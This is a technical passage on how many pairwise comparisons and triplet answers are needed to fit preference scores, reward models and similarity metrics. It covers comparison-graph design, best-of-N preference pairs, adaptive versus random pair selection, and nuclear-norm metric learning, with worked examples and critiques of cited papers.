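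An experiment on Mechanical Turk supports this ordering. For each of three tasks (judging the areas of circles, people's ages and distances between cities), the researchers randomly assigned 140 workers to five designs. Comparing all pairs gave the most accurate estimates overall, and the chain design gave the least accurate.

λ₂ exaggerates the difference between the designs. It is 20 times smaller for the chain than for all pairs, but the chain's total squared error is only 3.7 times as large. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* conjectures that the total error follows the sum of the reciprocals of all the nonzero eigenvalues, which does give 3.7 here. *Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons in General Graphs and Graphs with Locality* (2023) likewise objects that bounds based on λ₂ miss the correct error rates, and favours a quantity from electrical engineering. Imagine each answer as a one-ohm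 resistor between the two items. The effective resistance R between any two items is then the resistance that a meter would show across the whole network, and for nearly even questions the standard error of their gap is 2√R. Resistances add along a chain, while parallel routes reduce them.

Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, combine the two measures. They bound the error in every gap at once, up to a constant, by

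√(R ln m) + (ln m)²/λ₂,

where λ₂ now comes from a Laplacian built from the number of comparisons instead of their shares. The first term is specific to the pair, and the second depends on the whole graph. Unlike earlier results, theirs doesn't require raters to see all items about equally often. If a developer picks pairs at random, the scores become accurate once the average item meets more than about (ln m)² others, again up to a constant. For 1,000 items that is 48, while about 7 are enough to connect the graph.

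The number of answers needed grows more slowly than the number of pairs. With 100 items instead of ten, there are 110 times as many pairs, but matching the accuracy of the ten-item all-pairs design would take about 12 times as many answers. That is about 10,900 answers, or roughly two per pair.

### What the star and the chain owe to Bradley-Terry

The star works because, under Bradley-Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If 75% of raters prefer pizza to ramen and 90% prefer pizza to curry, then 75% must prefer ramen to curry, even if no rater compares the two.

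A weaker assumption is that the items have a consistent order and that an item is at least as likely to beat a lower-ranked rival as a higher-ranked one. Ramen could then beat curry anywhere from 50% to 90% of the time. If every question had the same flip rate, pizza would beat both dishes equally often, so those answers would not show which of the two ranks higher.

Pananjady, Mao and colleagues (2017), in *Worst-case vs Average-case Design for Estimation from Fixed Pairwise Comparisons*, prove that under this weaker assumption the star and the chain can fail to recover the probabilities even with unlimited answers. For a star of ten items, the worst-case mean squared error in the probabilities is at least 0.18. Predicting 50% for every pair, which requires no answers, would give 0.225 when raters never err, so the star is hardly better in the worst case.

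Their worst case assumes an unlucky placement of the items in the graph. If the developer places items at random, the error is at most of order

(1/m) Σ 1/√(number of rivals of each item).

This is small when every item is compared with many others, even if the graph is in two pieces. If items are split at random into two separate groups of 50, an item's win rate within its group is a fair guide to its overall rank, although Bradley-Terry scores can't be compared across the groups. Random placement isn't enough in a star or a chain, where most items have only one or two opponents. A developer who doubts the logistic link should therefore give each item many different opponents.

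### Scores computed from features

Free scores are no use for a reply that nobody has compared yet. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study scores of the form θᵀφ, where φ is a list of d features of a prompt and reply, and θ holds the weights. In a language model, φ is usually the output of the network just before its final layer. They assume that φ is fixed, whereas the developers of InstructGPT also trained the layers that produce it. With probability at least 1 − δ, the maximum likelihood weights θ̂ satisfy

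(θ̂ − θ)ᵀ(Σ + λI)(θ̂ − θ) ≤ C·[(d + ln(1/δ))/(γ²n) + λB²].

Here Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, where x is the difference between the two replies' features. C is an unspecified constant, and B is a cap on the length of θ. The small number λ keeps the bound usable when the pairs never differ in some combination of features, but it adds a λB² term. If the pairs differ in every combination, λ can be zero, and the left side is then the mean squared error in the compared gaps. Giving each item its own feature turns Σ into the Laplacian, so the bound extends the earlier one, with d in place of m.

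The bound covers gaps like those in the training data, and Σ determines how far it extends to other gaps. Suppose the two replies in a typical training pair differ by one unit in length, but only one pair in a hundred differs in politeness, also by one unit. If the two differences are uncorrelated, Σ has entries 1 and 0.01 on its diagonal. The error in the politeness weight can then be ten times as large as the error in the length weight, and reducing it to the length weight's current error would take a hundred times as many answers. Collecting more pairs that differ in politeness would require far fewer answers.

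The remaining term, γ, depends on the largest gap G that the caps allow:

γ = 1/(2 + e^G + e^(−G)).

γ equals p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the more likely answer when the gap is G, and it is also the slope of the logistic function at G. As G rises from 1 to 4, γ falls from 0.197 to 0.018. Because the bound contains γ², it requires about 120 times as many answers. Zhu and colleagues set G to B times the maximum length of a feature list. Two scores can differ by twice that amount, and a later theorem on rankings in their paper uses the doubled value.

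Large gaps make answers less informative because the logistic curve flattens. When a gap grows from 0 to 1, the share of raters who choose the better reply rises by 23 points, from 50% to 73%. When it grows from 4 to 5, the share rises by only about 1 point, from 98.2% to 99.3%, which is hard to detect. If a share p of the n answers for a pair favor the better reply, the standard error of the estimated gap is about 1/√(np(1 − p)). Reducing it to 0.2 takes 100 answers if the raters split evenly and about 1,400 if the gap is 4. The bound is even more pessimistic because it treats every question as if it had the largest possible gap.

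A developer needs many answers to a lopsided question only to estimate the size of the gap between the two replies. If 98% of annotators would choose the better reply, a single answer identifies it 98% of the time.

### True gaps and connectivity

A model can predict which of two replies is better as long as its errors are smaller than the true gap between their scores. Pukdee and colleagues use this to bound the accuracy of any class of models, including neural networks. They define accuracy as the share of test pairs that the model puts in the same order as the true scores, so noise in human judgments does not set an upper limit on it.

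Choose any threshold k. The model can get a pair wrong only if the true gap is below k or the error in the gap is at least k. The share of pairs with errors that large is at most the mean squared error divided by k². This gives

accuracy ≥ P(|true gap| ≥ k) − K/(k²·connectivity).

K depends on the model class and the number of answers, and K divided by the connectivity bounds the mean squared error in the test gaps. If this bound is 0.09 and 80% of test pairs have a true gap of at least 1, the accuracy is at least 80% − 9% = 71%. Halving the connectivity would lower this guarantee to 62%, and doubling all the true gaps would raise it to about 78%.

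Connectivity measures how well the training pairs cover the test pairs. For any two models in the class, the mean squared difference between their gaps can be computed on the training pairs and on the test pairs. Connectivity is the smallest ratio of the first to the second over all such pairs of models. It is zero if two models can agree on every training pair but disagree on the test pairs, because the training data cannot then be used to tell which is right. Pukdee and colleagues show that connectivity reduces to mλ₂ for free scores and uniformly drawn test items. For scores linear in features, it is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ after the features are rescaled so that the test pairs vary equally in every direction. Adding models to the class can lower connectivity but cannot raise it, because the minimum is then taken over more pairs of models.

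The more general bound usually shrinks more slowly as n grows, with K shrinking like 1/√n, whereas the bound on the squared error for linear scores shrinks like 1/n.

In another run of their 16-item simulation, Pukdee and colleagues varied how good the rejected answers were, adjusting the chosen ones to keep the true scores the same. Connectivity was 3.3 when they drew rejected answers uniformly, and it peaked at about 4.0 when the rejected answers were slightly worse than that. It fell to 0.03 when rejected answers were almost always among the worst, and to 0.006 when they were almost always among the best. Accuracy was poor at both extremes. With very easy rejected answers, few pairs compare good answers with each other, and with very hard ones, few pairs include bad answers. Between the extremes, high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy.

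In two further experiments, they varied the gaps between scores. Spreading the scores out evenly without changing their order improved accuracy, mostly when there were few comparisons. Choosing the rejected answers to maximise connectivity helped when the true gaps were large but not when they were small.

They also tested the idea on real data by training linear reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets, using fixed features from the language model Llama 3.1 8B. The test pairs all came from UltraFeedback, and another reward model, Skywork, supplied the correct answers.

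| Training data | Average fitted gap | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF contain many comparisons about safety, whereas UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that SHP did better than HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, despite its smaller gaps, because of its connectivity, and that UltraFeedback did better than SHP because of its gaps.

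This is a reasonable reading, but four datasets are weak evidence for a theory with two explanatory quantities. PKU-SafeRLHF has slightly higher accuracy than HH-RLHF, with about a quarter of its connectivity. The gaps in the table come from the fitted models, while the theorem concerns true gaps. The datasets also come from different labellers, some of whom may simply agree more with Skywork.

The connectivity figures are odd too. Connectivity is by definition 1 when training and test pairs have the same distribution, but UltraFeedback's connectivity to its own test set is 0.0009, lower than SHP's. Either the two parts of UltraFeedback differ more than expected, or 10,000 pairs are too few to estimate the worst direction among thousands of features. A developer could still use the measure to spot a dataset that hardly covers the intended use, but it isn't reliable enough for choosing between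 two similar datasets.

### Pairs built from the best of N replies

Developers often generate N replies to a prompt, then use the best as the chosen reply and one of the others as the rejected reply. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs.

The simplest case draws the rejected reply independently from the same generator. Let F be the share of the generator's replies that are no better than a given reply. If each reply is individually rare, the chance that it is the best of N is proportional to F^(N−1) times its ordinary chance of appearing. Its fitted score is the logarithm of the ratio between these two chances:

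(N − 1) ln F + constant.

The scores rise with F, so they rank replies correctly, but their sizes depend on N. The scores of replies at the 90th and 45th percentiles differ by (N − 1) ln 2. When the data pairs these two replies, the better one is the chosen reply 67% of the time for N = 2 and 99% for N = 8. These percentages reflect how the developer built the pairs and don't measure how many people prefer the better reply.

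In practice, the rejected reply is usually either a random pick from the same N candidates or the worst of them. The better reply then wins every time, so no finite Bradley-Terry scores fit exactly. With a cap on the scores, the fitted model approaches the one fitted to independent draws as N grows.

A larger N widens the gaps between paired replies but makes the comparisons less varied. The comparison graph approaches a star centred on the best reply if the rejected reply is chosen at random, or a single edge if the worst reply is always the rejected one. The earlier star gave accurate scores because its items were evenly matched. Here the central reply wins almost every time, so it takes many answers to distinguish a reply that loses 99% of its comparisons from one that loses 99.9%.

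The best N therefore depends on how many pairs the developer can collect. In simulations with independently drawn rejected replies, a larger N was more accurate when there were few pairs. With 8,192 pairs or more, N = 2 was at least as accurate, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points. On UltraFeedback prompts, a small N never became more accurate than a large one. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, though using N = 2 required only half as many generated replies.

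Pukdee and colleagues recommend a large N when labels are scarce. This is good advice if a rater can pick the best of N at a glance, as may be possible with images, but it is more doubtful for long texts. A knockout tournament needs N − 1 comparisons to find the best reply, not at most log₂ N as they say, which is the number of rounds. Finding the best of 16 replies for 2,048 prompts would take 30,720 comparisons, nearly four times the 8,192 needed with N = 2. In their experiment a reward model picked the winners, so human raters did not have to make these comparisons.

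The choice of generator also matters, because the formula gives two replies a wider gap when the generator produces more replies of intermediate quality. For a safety model, this suggests including many replies that fall between harmful and acceptable. On PKU-SafeRLHF, adding low-scoring replies improved accuracy, and adding high-scoring replies reduced it substantially.

### Random or adaptive choice of pairs

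An adaptive method uses the answers so far to choose the next question. Without noise, it can need far fewer comparisons than choosing pairs at random. To sort 100 items, a standard algorithm needs at most 573 comparisons. Random pairs would have to include all 99 pairs of neighbours in the final order, because only a direct comparison can settle which of two neighbours is better. On average, that takes about 4,900 of the 4,950 possible pairs.

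Jamieson and Nowak (2011) studied adaptive ranking under the ideal-point model, with items in a low-dimensional space. Most orderings of the items are impossible in such a space, so fewer well-chosen comparisons can identify the right one.

Noise reduces the advantage of choosing pairs adaptively. Raters are often almost evenly split on items that are next to each other in the order, so an adaptive method designed to recover the exact order will use most of its comparisons on those pairs. A developer who only wants to predict raters' answers gains little from ordering them correctly.

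For scores linear in features, Zhu and colleagues suggest asking about the pair whose feature difference x has the largest

xᵀ(Σ + λI)⁻¹x,

meaning the pair that past comparisons cover worst. With free scores, this is the pair with the highest effective resistance. In the chain of ten items, it is the two ends. Spending 100 more answers on them turns the chain into a ring and cuts the largest standard error from 0.60 to 0.32. The rule looks only at which questions raters have already answered, so a developer can plan all the pairs in advance.

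Liu and colleagues describe methods that also choose the rater, sending questions to the people whose expertise should help most. They caution that these methods rely on approximations that researchers have not fully studied for deep networks.

Recent experiments with language models have produced conflicting results on whether choosing pairs adaptively is worth the extra effort. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports that actively chosen pairs produce significantly stronger reward models and chatbots than pairs chosen by fixed rules. It also finds that looking for the best reply differs from looking for the most informative pair.

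In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues found no consistent gain from choosing pairs adaptively rather than at random. They trained chatbots of up to 7 billion parameters with DPO, using AI judges to compare replies that the chatbots generated during training. The adaptive method took about 20 times as long per round, but it seemed to prevent some failures. On a harmlessness task with two of the judges, the small model Gemma 2B lost an average of 10 to 12 points on general benchmarks when trained on random pairs, and almost nothing when trained on adaptive ones. The random runs varied so much that a few collapses probably explain the average loss.

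Oh and colleagues tested only one adaptive method, which may have been a poor one. It picked prompts on which the chatbot was uncertain, then the pairs with the largest predicted gaps. Under Bradley-Terry, human judgments of such pairs carry the least information about the size of a gap. They also trained chatbots directly, so their result doesn't show what would happen with a separate reward model.

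*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tests reward models more directly. Each model scores eight replies to each of 1,000 held-out prompts, and two other reward models judge its highest-scoring reply for each prompt. One baseline is a reward model trained on random pairs. This test is useful because picking good replies is closer to a reward model's purpose than ordering two given ones.

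Random pairs are a sensible default when the prompts resemble the intended use and replies are easy to generate. Choosing pairs adaptively is more promising when each answer is expensive, as with medical experts, or when random pairs rarely contain the differences that matter. Either way, the test pairs should be a random sample from the intended use, since an error rate measured on adaptively chosen pairs would be a poor guide to the error rate on ordinary ones.

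### Setting a budget

The bounds show how the required number of answers changes with the number of items, features and comparisons, but they omit the constant needed to calculate it. In the simulations for *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, the constant multiplying m²/n ranged from near 0 to 9. For 100 items and a typical score error of 0.1, a constant of 1 would require 10,000 answers, and a constant of 9 would require 90,000.

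The bounds also cover the worst case. With 10,000 pairs, the 4,096-number features from Llama 3.1 8B and the most favourable γ, the bound for linear scores allows a typical gap error of 2.6 even if C is only 1. An error that large could make an evenly split question look like a 93/7 split. Yet Pukdee and colleagues' models, trained on the same features and number of pairs, were right on 74% to 82% of test pairs.

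A pilot study is therefore a better basis for a budget. The developer should first decide which comparisons the model has to get right, and set aside a random sample of them for testing. Asking several raters the same few hundred questions gives a rough estimate of the noise floor. Most of the remaining answers should be for new pairs, which cover more differences between replies than repeated questions do. Before buying more answers, the developer should check that the comparison graph is connected, or use Σ to check that the training pairs vary enough in every direction that matters for the test pairs.

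The next step is to train on subsets of the pilot data and see how quickly the error falls. Suppose the error rate on new answers is 32% with 1,000 training pairs and 29% with 4,000. If the excess error shrinks like 1/√n, quadrupling the pairs halved it from 6 points to 3, so the error rate approaches 26% and should be 27.5% with 16,000 pairs. If the excess shrinks like 1/n, the error rate approaches 28% and should be 28.25% with 16,000 pairs. A third training size helps to distinguish the two curves.

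The test set has to be large enough to show such differences. With 1,000 test answers, the uncertainty is 3 points, as large as the whole improvement in the example. With 10,000 answers, it falls to about 0.9 points. Testing every model on the same questions also makes the comparison more precise.

On the slower curve, going from 16,000 to 64,000 pairs would lower the error rate by only another 0.75 points. If the curve levels off well above the estimated noise floor, the developer should look for kinds of comparisons missing from the data or try a different model before paying for more pairs of the same kind.

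## Fitting a distance to triplet answers when items have features

A distance usually has many more parameters to learn than a score. With p features, a linear score has p weights, while the matrix M of a Mahalanobis metric has p(p + 1)/2 separate entries, or 5,050 for 100 features. Researchers can rarely collect enough triplets to determine every entry, so they usually assume that people judge similarity by only a few combinations of features.

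### From a triplet to a change in the matrix

Suppose a rater says whether item h is more like i or like j. Let u = x_h − x_i and v = x_h − x_j be the differences in features. The gap is

g = vᵀMv − uᵀMu = ⟨A, M⟩, with A = vvᵀ − uuᵀ,

where ⟨A, M⟩ means multiplying the two matrices entry by entry and adding up the products. A contains only features, so the developer knows it before anyone answers. The gap is therefore linear in the entries of M, and any convex loss of the signed gap is also convex in M.

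As an example, describe dishes by two features, broth (0 or 1) and richness (0 to 3). Ramen is (1, 3), pho is (1, 1) and spaghetti is (0, 2). Ramen differs from pho by u = (0, 2) and from spaghetti by v = (1, 1). With semicolons separating the rows of a matrix,

A = [1, 1; 1, 1] − [0, 0; 0, 4] = [1, 1; 1, −3].

M starts as the identity matrix, which weights both features equally. Ramen's squared distance is 4 to pho and 2 to spaghetti, so the gap is −2 and the model predicts spaghetti. If the rater answers pho, the label is +1, the signed gap is −2 and the hinge loss is 3.

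As long as the signed gap is below 1, a gradient step on the hinge loss adds a multiple of yA to M. With a step size of 0.1, the new matrix is

M = [1.1, 0.1; 0.1, 0.7].

Broth, which ramen shares with pho, now counts for more, and richness counts for less. The squared distances are now 2.8 to pho and 2.0 to spaghetti. The model still predicts spaghetti, but the gap has narrowed to −0.8 and the loss has fallen to 1.8. Two more steps would bring the gap to 1.6 and the loss to zero. With the logistic loss, the first step would have been 0.88 times as long. In a real fit, each step averages over all the triplets, many of which would change M in different ways.

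A step can also produce a matrix that isn't a distance. With a step size of 0.4, the first step gives [1.4, 0.4; 0.4, −0.2], and two dishes that differ only by one unit of richness would have a squared distance of −0.2. The standard repair is to compute the matrix's eigenvalues, here 1.49 and −0.29, and set the negative one to zero. This gives the closest positive semidefinite matrix, about [1.42, 0.33; 0.33, 0.08]. Its squared distance is

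(1.19 × difference in broth + 0.28 × difference in richness)²,

so the model now compares dishes on a single quantity, made up mostly of broth.

### Limiting the matrix to a few dimensions

The rank of M is the number of its nonzero eigenvalues. The repaired matrix has rank 1. A matrix of rank r reduces each item's p features to r weighted sums, and the distance between two items is the ordinary Euclidean distance between their sums.

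Limiting the rank directly would make the problem non-convex. For example, [1, 0; 0, 0] and [0, 0; 0, 1] both have rank 1, but their average has rank 2. Researchers therefore limit the nuclear norm, which for a positive semidefinite matrix is the sum of the eigenvalues. That sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, so it is easy to compute.

*A Non-Linear Structural Probe* (2021), a study of how language models represent grammar, describes this norm as the matrix version of the L1 penalty, which sets many weights to exactly zero. Suppose a gradient step leaves M with eigenvalues 1.2, 0.5 and 0.1, but the limit on their sum is 1.2. The closest allowed matrix has eigenvalues 0.95, 0.25 and 0. The first two each fall by 0.25, and the third becomes zero because it is less than 0.25. A limit on the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, would shrink all three by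 the same factor and leave the rank at 3.

A low-rank M suggests that a few combinations of features explain people's judgments, but it doesn't determine those combinations uniquely. With two combinations, for example, rotating them in their plane changes both without changing any distance. A row of zeros in M, by contrast, means that the corresponding feature has no effect on any distance. Jain and colleagues mention educational psychologists who collected comparisons of molecule drawings to find the few visual features that most influence beginning chemistry students. A sparse M, with many rows of zeros, would identify those features more directly than one that is only low-rank.

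Either reading can mislead when features are correlated. If dishes with more broth are always served hotter, we can't tell from the answers which of the two features people use.

*Perceptual adjustment queries and an inverted measurement paradigm for low-rank metric learning* (Xu, McRae and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons to expect a low-rank metric. People may judge by a small number of interpretable features, and in the image generator StyleGAN2 a few directions account for most of the meaningful changes to a picture.

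### Solving and testing

The full problem is to minimise the average loss over all positive semidefinite matrices whose nuclear norm is at most λ. Both the loss and the set of allowed matrices are convex, so every local minimum is a global minimum. A developer can alternate gradient steps with adjustments to the eigenvalues that return the matrix to the allowed set, or use general software, as Tatli and colleagues did with CVXPY and MOSEK on a laptop. Learning the r weighted sums directly would involve fewer numbers, but that problem is not convex.

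λ controls how flexible the model is. If it is too small, the gaps stay small and the model may miss features that matter. If it is too large, the model can fit the raters' mistakes. The usual way to choose it is to fit M with several values and keep the one with the lowest loss on triplets outside the training set.

The final test needs another set of triplets, and which triplets to use depends on whether the model will be applied to new items. Tatli and colleagues tested on Food-100, a dataset of about 190,000 answers comparing 100 dishes. They set aside 20 dishes at random and trained only on triplets that contained none of them. Because they drew the test triplets from the whole dataset, about half should have included at least one of those 20 dishes. The error rate on those triplets alone would better measure how well the distance works for new dishes.

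### How many triplets the fit needs

The main guarantee in Jain and colleagues' paper covers matrices with a nuclear norm of at most λ and no gap larger than γ. There are m items, scaled so that the longest feature vector has length 1. The learner sees n triplets, each picked uniformly at random from all those the items can form, with independent answers. L is the steepest slope of the loss, which is 1 for both the hinge and the logistic loss. With probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted matrix M̂ and the best matrix in the class, M*, satisfy

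R(M̂) − R(M*) ≤ 4L·[√(140λ²s·ln p / n) + 2λ·ln p / n] + √(2L²γ²·ln(2/δ) / n).

(The published formula omits λ from the second term, but the proof includes it.) R is the expected surrogate loss, so turning this into a guarantee about errors requires the extra steps described earlier for such theorems.

The first term usually dominates. It depends on λ and on s, the average squared position of the items along the direction in which this average is largest. For feature vectors of length 1, s is 1 if they all lie along one line and about 1/p if they spread evenly in all directions. The second term shrinks like 1/n and soon becomes negligible. The third allows for an unlucky sample and grows with the largest gap.

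To see how n depends on rank, suppose the features are independent normal variables with variance 1/p, so that feature vectors have length close to 1. Let the true matrix have rank r, with r equal eigenvalues of p/√r. Its average entry then has a size that doesn't depend on p or r. The typical gap doesn't depend on them either. The nuclear norm is

λ = r × p/√r = p√r.

With enough items, s is at most about 5/p, so

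λ²s ≤ p²r × 5/p = 5rp.

The first term is therefore of order √(rp·ln p / n). The largest gap is at most of order r·ln m, so the third term adds only another logarithmic factor. Keeping the excess loss below a fixed level takes a number of triplets that grows like

r × p,

up to logarithms. With 100 features and rank 5, this is of order 500, compared with about 5,000 free entries in an unrestricted matrix. The figure makes sense because a symmetric matrix of rank 5 has only 490 free numbers.

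The formula is useful for the growth rate but not for deciding how many answers to collect. With all the constants included, the first term in this example falls to 0.1 only after about 2.6 billion answers, although 200 items can form only 3.9 million different triplets.

A reviewer of the paper by Jain and colleagues doubted that the theorem captures the dependence on the number of features, p, because p appears in it only as ln p. The rest of the dependence comes through λ and s, and finding it requires assumptions about how large M is and how the items are spread, as in the calculation above. If the items instead lay close to a line, s would be near 1, and the same λ would give a bound of order rp² rather than rp.

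Tatli and colleagues' newer bounds, which also cover unseen items, don't require more items than features. With a limit on the Frobenius norm, they need of order p² triplets, or 10,000 for 100 features. Their nuclear-norm bound has no counterpart to s, so it doesn't improve when the features are well spread. For the matrices in this example, it would require of order rp² triplets, more than their Frobenius bound. When the features are well spread, the more general guarantee therefore requires more triplets.

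### Why the bound has this form

The proof measures how well the class of matrices can fit random labels. Replace every rater's answer with a coin toss ε_k, equal to +1 or −1. No matrix can predict coin tosses on new triplets, so any success in fitting them comes from the class being flexible. The best average agreement is the largest value, over all allowed M, of

(1/n) Σ ε_k⟨A_k, M⟩ = ⟨(1/n) Σ ε_kA_k, M⟩.

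Since the eigenvalues of M sum to at most λ, the agreement is greatest when M puts the whole sum on the direction in which the random matrix (1/n) Σ ε_kA_k is largest. The agreement is therefore at most λ times the largest absolute eigenvalue of that matrix.

The random signs largely cancel, so this eigenvalue shrinks roughly like √(s·ln p / n). The matrix Bernstein inequality, a general result about sums of random matrices, gives the precise bound, including the logarithm. Multiplying by λ gives the first term of the theorem. Standard arguments then bound the excess loss by a constant times the agreement with random labels, plus a term that allows for chance.

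The argument also explains why the nuclear norm suits low-rank matrices. With a Frobenius limit, the class can fit noise in all p directions, and the Frobenius norm of the random matrix can be √p times its largest eigenvalue. The true matrix in the example has Frobenius norm p and nuclear norm p√r. The agreement with noise is therefore proportional to p√p under the Frobenius limit and p√r under the nuclear limit, a ratio of √(p/r). Because the excess shrinks like 1/√n, reaching the same excess takes p/r times as many triplets with the Frobenius limit, or 20 times as many when p is 100 and r is 5.

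### Sparsity does not help in the worst case

Intuitively, fewer triplets should be enough if people ignore most features. Developers can encourage rows of zeros in M by limiting its ℓ1,2 norm, which is the sum of the lengths of its rows. No diagonal entry is larger than the length of its row, so the nuclear norm is never above the ℓ1,2 norm. The matrices with an ℓ1,2 norm of at most λ are therefore a proper subset of those with a nuclear norm of at most λ.

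Jain and colleagues nevertheless prove that this smaller class is no easier to learn in the worst case. They construct a problem in which, for every fitting method, some matrix in the smaller class leaves an expected excess loss of at least a constant times

√(λ²s / n).

This matches the first term of the upper bound for the larger class, apart from the logarithm and the constants. They conclude that the nuclear norm may be the better choice in practice because it assumes less about the true matrix.

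The theorem's construction is not very sparse. Each item has its own feature, and a quarter of the features matter. With 100 features, there are about 2 × 10²³ ways to choose which 25 matter, so identifying the right set takes 78 bits, and each answer provides at most one. If only 5 of the 100 features matter, identifying them takes 26 bits. Once they are known, M has 15 free parameters, compared with 490 for a general matrix of rank 5. The theorem doesn't rule out large savings when so few features matter.

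The construction also has λ²s = p, so some problems need a number of triplets proportional to p. This confirms that the bound depends correctly on λ and s, but it doesn't prove that every problem of rank r needs r × p triplets.

### Predicting answers and recovering the matrix

M and 2M predict the same triplet answers, so a matrix can predict every answer correctly and still have the wrong scale. Kumar and Dasgupta (2024), in *Learning Smooth Distance Functions via Queries*, study a learner who chooses the triplets and receives exact answers, including ties. Each tie gives a linear equation, ⟨A, M⟩ = 0, but 2M also satisfies it, so even exact answers don't determine the scale. *Dictionary Learning* (2025), which uses triplets to recover a matrix of features, therefore treats two matrices as equivalent if they differ only by a positive factor.

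As with scores, we can recover the scale of the distance from the noise if we know the link function. This requires the log loss for the true link, which is the logistic loss when the link is logistic. Minimizing the hinge loss doesn't recover the scale, even when the fitted distance predicts answers well.

With the right log loss, the excess risk is again at least twice the average squared error in the answer probabilities. If c is the smallest slope of the link function between −γ and γ, then a difference in gaps changes the probability by at least c times as much. Together these facts give

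2c² × (average squared error in the gaps) ≤ R(M̂) − R(M*),

where M* is now the true matrix.

With the logistic link and gaps of at most 2, c is 0.105, and an excess log loss of 0.01 means the typical error in a gap is at most 0.67. If gaps can be as large as 4, c falls to 0.018, and the same excess allows a typical error of up to 4.0, as large as the largest gap. Large gaps between distances are hard to recover for the same reason as large score gaps.

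The last step recovers M from the gaps. A gap is the difference between two squared distances, so adding the same constant to the squared distance between every pair of different items changes no gap. Jain and colleagues show that this is the only ambiguity and that low rank removes it.

Consider five items at positions 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line. Subtract the average position, 2, and form the Gram matrix, whose entries are the products of two items' positions. One of its eigenvalues is 4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4 = 10, and the other four are zero. Adding a constant to the squared distances shifts four of the five eigenvalues by half that constant. (The fifth belongs to moving all items together and stays at zero.) The gaps alone determine these four eigenvalues only up to a common shift, for example as

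7.5, −2.5, −2.5, −2.5.

But items on a line have only one nonzero eigenvalue, so the three equal eigenvalues must really be zero. Adding 2.5 to all four eigenvalues restores the 10, and with it the distances. The same method works in higher dimensions if there are enough items for the repeated eigenvalue to stand out. When there are at least two more items than features, the features themselves usually remove the ambiguity, because m equally distant items need m − 1 dimensions and no M can create more than p.

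Recovering M from the distances also requires the items to vary in every direction. The prediction bound contains the largest eigenvalue of the items' feature matrix XXᵀ, while the recovery bound contains the smallest. If all the dishes are about equally salty, a model can predict answers about them without learning how much saltiness matters, but its estimates of the saltiness entries in M may be far off. For well-spread features, the recovery bound on the average squared error in M's entries shrinks like 1/√n, so halving the guaranteed typical error in an entry takes 16 times as many answers.

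### Simulations

Jain and colleagues tested their results on 200 simulated items with normally distributed features, averaging over 20 trials. They compared a fit with a nuclear-norm limit, a fit with an ℓ1,2 limit, and a baseline that only required the matrix to be positive semidefinite. The ℓ1,2 limit did better when the true matrix was sparse, and the nuclear norm did better when it was low-rank but dense. The two stayed within a constant factor of each other, and both beat the baseline, especially when the true matrix was sparse. This supports the nuclear norm as a default, though the ℓ1,2 norm is worth trying when there is good reason to think that few features matter.

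They also counted the triplets needed to bring the expected loss within 10% of the true matrix's loss. This count grew roughly linearly as the rank rose from 1 to 10 with 100 features, and as the number of features rose from 10 to 100 at rank 10. Both results agree with the r × p rule. Tatli and colleagues saw similar growth in a noise-free simulation of a nonlinear distance, where reaching 70% accuracy took about 1,000 triplets at rank 2 and about 5,000 at rank 10.

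Xu and colleagues' simulation suggests a rough value for the constant. They generated noise-free answers from a random matrix of rank 10 with 50 features, which has 455 free numbers. Recovering the matrix with a relative error of 0.2 took at least 1,000 triplets, or more than two for each free number. It took about 600 answers with their own kind of question, in which people move a slider until an item no longer seems similar to a reference item. Real raters make mistakes, so both numbers would be higher in practice.

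All of these simulations generate answers from the kind of matrix the method assumes. Another reviewer of Jain and colleagues' paper asked for tests on large sets of real images or text. On real data, people's judgments may not match any Mahalanobis metric on the chosen features. Better features or a nonlinear distance might then help.

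## Fitting a distance without features, with a nonlinear distance, or for many raters

A Mahalanobis metric requires a feature vector for every item. When nobody knows which features matter, as may happen with smells or abstract shapes, the learner can instead use ordinal embedding, which fits a position for each item so that items raters find similar are close together. This suits a fixed collection of items that raters can compare many times, and it produces a map that researchers can inspect. It is a poor choice when new items keep arriving, because an item has no position until raters have compared it with others.

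### Finding positions from triplets alone

*Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding* (Jain, Jamieson and Nowak, 2016) studies m items at unknown points in d dimensions. If G is the Gram matrix of the positions, the squared distance between items i and j is G_ii + G_jj − 2G_ij. Each gap is therefore linear in G, and fitting G is a convex problem like fitting M. It is the same problem with one feature per item, equal to 1 for that item and 0 for all others. With m features, the r × p rule for linear metrics suggests that the number of triplets should grow like d × m.

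The matrix D of squared distances has a simple structure. Its entries are

D_ij = ‖x_i‖² + ‖x_j‖² − 2x_iᵀx_j.

The first two terms each form a matrix of rank 1, and the third forms a matrix of rank at most d. D therefore has rank at most d + 2, however many items there are. For example, 200 coordinates determine all 4,950 distances between 100 items on a flat map.

Suppose that no item lies further than 1 from the centre of the map and that the learner uses the hinge or logistic loss. With n randomly chosen triplets, the fitted positions then have an excess surrogate risk, compared with the true positions, of at most

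8√(18·d·m·ln m / n) + √(288·ln(2/δ) / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of triplets needed grows like d·m·ln m, which is 532 for 64 items in two dimensions. The constants make the bound far more demanding. Getting the first term down to 0.1 takes about 61 million answers, though 64 items form only 125,000 different triplets.

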